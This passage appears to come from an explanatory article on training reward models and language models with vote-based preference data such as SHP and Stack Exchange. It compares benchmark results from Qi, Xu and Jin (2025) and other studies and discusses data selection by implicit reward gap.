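The first five benchmarks are the company's own, and outsiders can't check them. The two public ones, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval, use a language model as judge and show smaller gains, perhaps because both scores were already above 90. Still, the trained model improved on every benchmark, including creative writing, which has little to do with most of Stack Exchange. Training on votes seems to work better before training on other preference data than in place of it, which fits what Askell and colleagues found in 2021.

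The benefit shrinks when a developer has plenty of labelled data. In a separate test, the team used 7-billion-parameter reward models to choose the best of 64 responses. Pretraining on votes raised the Arena Hard score by 4.4 points when the reward model was then trained on about 7,000 comparisons, but by only 2.2 points with 800,000.

### SHP in newer studies

Recent researchers have often tested new methods on SHP alongside other datasets. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) tested whether a small part of a preference dataset could replace the whole. They compared SHP with three synthetic datasets, whose labels come mostly from automatic scoring. They list SHP as human-annotated, although its labels come from votes.

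They trained reward models from Google's Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training data | Pairs | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 82.0 | 60.4 | 79.1 | 56.2 | 70.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 79.5 | 60.3 | 74.2 | 70.6 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 72.9 | 71.3 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 75.6 |
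| Skywork | 77,000 | 86.0 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 83.5 | 78.1 |

SHP is by far the largest dataset but has the lowest total. It did slightly better than UltraFeedback on ordinary chat and clearly better on safety. Its main weakness was reasoning, which is unsurprising for a dataset of everyday questions about topics such as cooking and law. A developer could reasonably use SHP for conversational advice and other data for mathematics and code.

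Qi and colleagues also used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter language model, Tülu 3, on each dataset. Among these studies, this is the most direct test of how Reddit votes affect a language model, because SHP contains no votes from other sites. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. Before this training, Tülu 3 won 2.6% of the comparisons, adjusted for answer length. Training on SHP raised this to 17.8%, nearly as high as the 18.1% to 18.7% for the three synthetic datasets.

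By this measure, Reddit votes produce a better language model. But four very different datasets had almost the same effect, so much of the gain may come from something they share rather than from Reddit users' judgment in particular. A random tenth of SHP was enough to reach 16.6%. The result is also much more favourable to Reddit votes than that of Ivison and colleagues, who found that SHP-2 improved instruction following far less than UltraFeedback did. The two studies used different starting models and mostly different tests, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

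Qi and colleagues took a model that had already been through preference training and calculated how strongly it favoured the winner of each pair over the loser. They then kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest values, on the theory that a model learns most from difficult examples. For SHP, training on this tenth worked about as well as training on the whole dataset, with scores of 70.6 on RewardBench and 17.9% on AlpacaEval. This suggests that many of SHP's pairs add little.

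This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' filtering experiment. A negative value means that the model favoured the response with fewer votes. SHP's labels are so hard to predict that the model very likely disagreed with more than a tenth of them. If so, it disagreed with the voters on every pair in the selected tenth. On Stack Exchange, training on such pairs taught a reward model almost the opposite of what the benchmarks reward, yet on SHP it apparently did no harm. The studies used different votes and selected the pairs with different models, but it isn't obvious why those differences would reverse the result. Until someone explains the discrepancy, developers should be cautious about using either method on Reddit votes.

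With any method, the result depends on who or what judges the trained model. Qi and colleagues used RewardBench and GPT-4o. Scoring with SteamSHP would have been circular, because SteamSHP was also trained on SHP. A better test would be to train two copies of the same language model, one with a reward model based on Reddit pairs and the other with a reward model based on an equal number of Stack Exchange pairs, then have people who haven't seen any votes choose the more helpful answers.
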